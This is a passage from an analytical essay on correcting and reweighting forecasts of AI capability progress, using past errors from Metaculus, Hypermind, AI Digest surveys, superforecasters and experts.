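By the end of 2024, Metaculus had the best record on benchmarks, followed by the tournament's AI experts. Metaculus's bias on more recent AI questions is unknown, so it's unclear whether choosing it again would have worked. Choosing "AI experts" was riskier than it looked, because the label covers different people each time. The tournament's experts had spent months on their forecasts. The published researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that December spent about 15 minutes, and their median date for a Millennium Prize problem was about 28 years too late.

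The best benchmark forecasts of that winter came from AI Digest's newsletter readers. They were fairly junior and had no track record as a group, so a user choosing sources by credentials or past accuracy would not have picked them.

The Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 strengthened the case for experts over superforecasters. But on the standing panel that began that summer, the two groups gave similar answers about a Millennium Prize problem. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was six minutes longer, and they expected an 8-hour horizon two years sooner.

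Choosing the better group also mattered less in the later forecast. On the tournament's AI questions, unbiased forecasters would have given the outcomes an average probability of about 50%. The superforecasters' average was 40 points below that and the experts' was 25 points below, so switching to the experts would have removed more than a third of the shortfall. If the 80% time horizon reaches 6 hours by the end of 2026, as Todd expects, the experts' spring forecast will have been 2.6 hours too low and the superforecasters' 2.5 hours too low. Switching from the experts to the superforecasters would then have removed only about 4% of the error.

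Todd still ranks experts above superforecasters over the 18 months to October 2026, so the order hasn't reversed everywhere. But no source has been shown to stay ahead through all three rounds.

### Correcting Hypermind's next forecast

Hypermind is a good test of correction because its crowd forecast the same benchmarks for successive years. In July 2022, its median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Results on the four benchmarks that had just resolved were, on average, 11.6 points higher than Hypermind had forecast, and adding that to the MMLU forecast gives 84.1%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the correction would have cut the error from 13.9 points to 2.3.

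Forecasters could change their answers until mid-August, so the final median may have differed slightly, but the result was far outside their range. An analyst could also have measured the past errors in other ways.

| Correction learned from the June 2022 results | MMLU forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| Mean error in points (+11.6) | 84.1% |
| Mean error in log-odds (+0.58) | 82.5% |
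| Median error in points (+6.4) | 78.9% |
| Error on MMLU alone (+10.4 points) | 82.9% |
| Mean error if Google had published Minerva a day later (+0.8 points) | 73.3% |
| **Actual result** | **86.4%** |

Every version of the correction would have helped, and none would have overshot. But the mean correction worked so well partly by luck, because most of it came from Minerva appearing on the day the questions closed. The error on MMLU alone doesn't depend on Minerva's timing, but it is a single result.

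The same correction would probably have helped less on MATH. Hypermind's range for 2023 already contained the result of 69.6%. Steinhardt's median was slightly too high and Metaculus expected a little more progress than he did, so adding 11.6 points to either forecast would have made it less accurate.

### Moving the correction to another pool

An analyst often has no record of a pool of forecasters' past errors and must borrow a correction from another pool. For example, AI Digest's survey of late 2024 had no earlier round, so an analyst might have applied Hypermind's correction from 2022.

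| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Forecast plus 11.6 points | Forecast plus 0.58 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 92.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 51.6% | 54.4% |
| **Mean signed error (points)** | **+6.6** | – | **−5.1** | **−4.6** |
| **Mean absolute error (points)** | **10.1** | – | **9.8** | **8.4** |

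Adding 11.6 points turns an average underestimate into an overestimate almost as large and barely improves accuracy. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld get much better, while those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath get much worse.

A better estimate of the bias wouldn't have helped much. The mean absolute error is 9.75 for any shift between 0.7 and 12.6 points, because changing the shift within that range improves two forecasts by exactly as much as it worsens the other two. Even an analyst who knew in advance that this pool's average error would be 6.6 points could have removed the bias but hardly reduced the mean absolute error. Half of Hypermind's correction gives the same absolute error and reduces the mean signed error to +0.7.

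Applying the correction in log-odds keeps the SWE-bench forecast from nearly reaching 100%, which accounts for most of the improvement from 9.8 to 8.4. It also moves forecasts near 50% the most, so it worsens the FrontierMath forecast slightly more. If we also measure the errors in log-odds, the mean absolute error is 0.54 both before and after the correction, so whether the correction appears to help depends on the scale.

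Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a whole should change much after overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified, because their reasons for expecting fast progress were mostly sound. An analyst who follows that advice would give the −7.1 error less weight and make a larger upward correction. But an analyst who leaves out errors that look like bad luck can easily arrive at whatever correction they already favour.

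Some errors do have a clear cause that won't recur. The survey's revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure. With the right figure, the same expected growth would have produced a forecast that was too low by a factor of only 1.4. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives $171 billion, while multiplying it by 1.4 gives about $126 billion. Some upward correction was justified, since the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July, but an analyst who ignored the cause of the earlier error would have added about $45 billion more than one who accounted for it.

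### Reweighting and correcting the 2022 tournament

Weighting the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally gives the four AI outcomes an average probability of about 17%. Using the experts alone raises that to about 25%, still only half of what unbiased forecasts would have averaged.

Those figures use all four outcomes at once, but an analyst at the start of 2025 would have known only the results for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The Olympiad medal came in July, so we can learn from the first three questions and test on the fourth.

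The two groups can be reweighted by the product of the probabilities each gave to the three known outcomes. The experts' product is 17 times the superforecasters', so if the groups began with equal weight, the experts would now have 95% and the superforecasters 5%. That raises the combined forecast of an Olympiad gold medal from 5.5% to 8.3%. Giving the experts all the weight would raise it only to 8.6%, their own forecast.

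The correction first converts the same probabilities to the probit scale, where 50% is zero. An unbiased source's values would average about zero over many questions. The equally weighted pool's three values average −0.83, so the correction adds 0.83 to its next forecast on that scale.

| Source | Probit correction | Forecast of Olympiad gold before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
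| Superforecasters | +1.21 | 2.3% | 22% |
| Experts | +0.54 | 8.6% | 21% |
| Equal weights | +0.83 | 5.5% | 22% |
| 95% experts, 5% superforecasters | +0.57 | 8.3% | 21% |

Correction raised the forecast far more than any reweighting could. It also made the choice of group almost irrelevant, because the superforecasters had been more biased on the three benchmarks and the larger correction to their forecast brought it level with the experts'.

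Selecting the experts first and then correcting them therefore gained nothing over correcting the whole pool. We would expect this if each group's bias is about the same from one question to the next. If the superforecasters had become less biased by the time of the Olympiad question, their larger correction would have overshot.

The three past results came from one surge in language models, so they are weak evidence of a lasting bias. Even if they had been independent, the average of three positions would have a standard error of about 0.6, not much less than the correction. Applying half the correction to the equally weighted pool gives 12%, which is still higher than any reweighting gives. The test also uses a milestone that happened early, which favours any method that raises probabilities. If there had been no medal, the full correction would have worsened the pool's Brier score from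 0.003 to 0.05.

### Rewarding luck

If AI advances quickly for a few years, the most bullish forecasters will look best whether or not they know anything. A user who selects them may just be choosing people whose general attitude suited that period.

The AI Digest survey supports this concern. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than the rest, though chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

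Short-run accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. A user who selected the most accurate quarter would have had much the same range of views about the risks of AI as among all participants.

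On the other hand, bullish groups have done better on several kinds of AI question since 2022, including mathematics, programming and revenue. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the questions were independent, but they all come from one period of rapid progress. A slower period would be a much better test of whether the bullish forecasters have skill.

The same objection applies to correction, as the effect of Minerva's timing on Hypermind's correction showed. But it's easy to apply only half of a correction, and there is no equivalent option when selecting a single source.

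### Biases that change

Correction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, but correcting for some early errors would have moved later forecasts in the wrong direction. In the 2021 study, Metaculus users had expected more AI developments than occurred, so a correction based on those questions would have lowered forecasts of AI progress shortly before Minerva and ChatGPT.

Published researchers also once looked unbiased. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers had forecast 32 milestones. AI had begun writing high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or master Angry Birds. The article judged the forecasts "just right" overall. An analyst relying on that verdict would not have corrected the December 2024 survey, which was off by 28 years on Millennium Prize problems. Average accuracy across 32 varied milestones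 was a poor guide to accuracy on the hardest mathematics.

A bias may also shrink because forecasters notice it and correct it themselves. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that had made his early forecasts too low, and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Adjusting his later forecasts based on his earlier errors would have corrected for the same mistakes twice.

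Knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it, though. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU scores again in 2023, despite their miss the year before and Steinhardt's public warning.

Others overcorrect, as AI Digest's respondents did slightly on FrontierMath after o3's announcement. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI overestimated by more. In May 2025, he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable, but the result was 40.7%. He thinks he changed his mind too much after o3.

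Changes like these are hard to detect from outside. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models and Metaculus forecasters across subjects. Before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which the paper attributes to the models having learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. Its possible explanations for what happened afterwards include forecasters noticing the models' biases and correcting for them, and Metaculus asking different questions. An analyst who sees a pool's average error shrink faces the same ambiguity, and should drop the old correction only if the forecasters have started correcting for the bias themselves.

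The analyst can ask forecasters whether they have already adjusted for past errors, and can give more weight to recent rounds. Neither is a complete solution, because forecasters may not know how much they have adjusted and recent rounds contain few results.

### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

Governments and companies often care less about benchmark scores than about thresholds, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A correction learned from benchmarks may not apply to such thresholds.

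Biologists and superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test years later than it did, so correcting their forecasts toward faster progress would have helped. But superforecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial, so an upward correction based on test scores would have made that forecast worse.

Some thresholds also depend on what a company declares. For example, AI Digest asked in its survey whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The table applies the tournament's correction of 0.83 to the median answers.

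| OpenAI risk rating | Median forecast | After correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 86% | Raised |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 62% | Raised |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 89% | Raised |
| Persuasion | 40% | 72% | OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 |

On the three scored questions, the correction lowers the mean Brier score from 0.26 to 0.06, but all three resolved "yes", so any increase in the forecasts would have helped. On the persuasion question, the correction would have raised the forecast to 72% for a rating that OpenAI then abolished, which a capability correction can't anticipate.

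Forecasting the capability separately from its announcement is safer. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a model reaches a dangerous capability this year and a 60% chance that the company would then announce it. The chance of an announcement is 30%. If the forecaster's record on capabilities justifies raising the 50% to 80%, the chance of an announcement becomes 48%. Applying the same probit correction to the 30% would give 62%, which is impossible if the company would announce the capability only 60% of the time.

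Forecasts about declarations can have their own bias. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, and it suspects that a similar belief slightly lowered their forecasts for the biological rating. Both forecasts turned out too low. Correcting for this bias would raise the 60% in the example but would not change the capability forecast.

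The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, another threshold that depends on someone's judgment. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Applying each group's correction from the three benchmarks would raise those figures to 13% and 21%. But the benchmarks don't show how demanding Bostrom's standard is, so there is little reason to trust either corrected figure.

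Even the benchmark record is less reliable than it looks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the data behind such forecasts. It found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the same scale, that testing methods changed, and that many results came from a few sources. Projecting when a score will cross a threshold makes sense only if the score keeps measuring the same thing.

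Two of the errors used above have this problem. A major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks depend on live web pages. Many survey respondents started from a FrontierMath score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's tests determined the answer to the survey question. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was only about 18.7%, so by its measure these respondents started about 5 points too high. Any correction learned from such results would partly correct for changes in the test.

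Artificial general intelligence has no past outcomes to learn from, so an analyst could try to learn from revisions instead, since a forecast that keeps moving in one direction was probably biased. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Moving the date another 37 years earlier would put it in 1996, which has already passed. Correcting the remaining time instead would avoid this problem, but the analyst would still be assuming that the forecasters haven't yet corrected the bias themselves.

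### Combining the remedies

One way to combine methods is to start from a trend line and then add human judgment. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every 4 months would take it to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, while the panel's experts expected 3.4. The geometric mean of the two forecasts, which suits quantities that grow by doubling, is 4.7 hours. If the horizon reaches 6 hours, the trend alone will have been the most accurate of the three forecasts, and averaging it with the experts' forecast will have reintroduced much of their bias. But an analyst who had chosen a 3-month doubling time would have forecast over 10 hours, and averaging would then have helped.

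Forecasters can also correct a trend line for its past errors. The 7-month trend from March 2025 gave a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours for November 2025, but METR measured 5.3 hours that month, so the trend was too low by a factor of 2.4. Extending the long-run trend for another year gave 19 hours for November 2026, and multiplying by 2.4 raises that to 46. The reported horizon was 27 hours, so the correction appears to have turned a modest underestimate into a larger overestimate.

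That verdict depends on METR's change of tasks. If progress continued at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported, the new tasks must have cut measured horizons by a little under half. Then 27 hours on the new tasks would equal about 48 hours on the old ones, and the corrected forecast would have been almost exactly right.

Another approach is to pair sources that err in opposite directions. This happened by accident in AI Digest's survey, because some people forecast FrontierMath before o3 and others afterwards. If the earlier group's median were 30% below the result and the later group's 10% above, an average that gave the earlier group a quarter of the weight would match the result, while an equally weighted one would be 10% too low. No one could have known the right weights in advance, so the survey's near-perfect pooled median is weak evidence for pairing.

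*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tries to create such pairs deliberately. In one version, a language model is given a summary of human forecasts, estimates how far they are from the truth, and moves twice that distance from them in the same direction. If people give an event 20% and the model's estimate is 35%, it answers 50%, so the average of the two forecasts is 35%. In another version, the model is only asked to judge whether the human forecasts are too high or too low, and then to err in the opposite direction.

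The first version is equivalent to after-the-fact correction, except that the model guesses the error instead of calculating it from past results. If the guess is wrong, the average is wrong by the same amount. The method also fails near the ends of the scale. If people forecast 60% and the model's estimate of the true probability is 85%, the model would have to answer 110% for the average to reach 85%. Its answer can't exceed 100%, so the average can't exceed 80%.

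Language models may also be bad at estimating how far people underestimate AI, since they seem to have learned many of the same biases. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models tended to predict scientific advances too late. Most models leaned towards "no" when asked whether an advance would be feasible at all, though GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes". Their accuracy on this question was close to chance. A model that also predicts advances too late would correct people's forecasts too little, or not at all. An analyst with even a few past results could use them to check the model's guesses.

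### Published advice on weighting forecasters

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues are cautious about choosing between types of forecaster. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but the reviewers find "no empirical basis for weighting them" on artificial general intelligence. The two groups switched order between 2022 and 2026, which supports that caution.

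The review recommends collecting better records through frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy scores for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could use these scores to weight longer-range forecasts, though the review describes how to do this as an open problem because long-range questions resolve so differently from short-range ones. The tournaments would also supply the past errors needed to correct biased forecasts, as long as organisers publish signed errors as well as accuracy scores.

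The review also favours methods that rest on different assumptions, because forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives and may therefore make the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. This advice suits pooling better than selection, but following it won't remove a bias that all the available methods share.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as more robust signals than predictions of specific dates. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, so they don't show that a forecast based on computing power would have smaller errors. Sarma and colleagues also don't give a rule for how much to adjust a forecast that has been too low before. They advise planners to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of relying on one date.

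The closest evidence on correction is still Satopää and colleagues' work on geopolitical forecasts, in which recalibration reduced bias and reweighting mostly reduced noise. The Olympiad calculation gives the same result for AI, but it uses only one question. The Forecasting Research Institute expects its next large set of tournament results in 2030. Until then, its monthly panel is a better source of new errors to learn from, because the same people keep answering and many questions resolve within a year or two.
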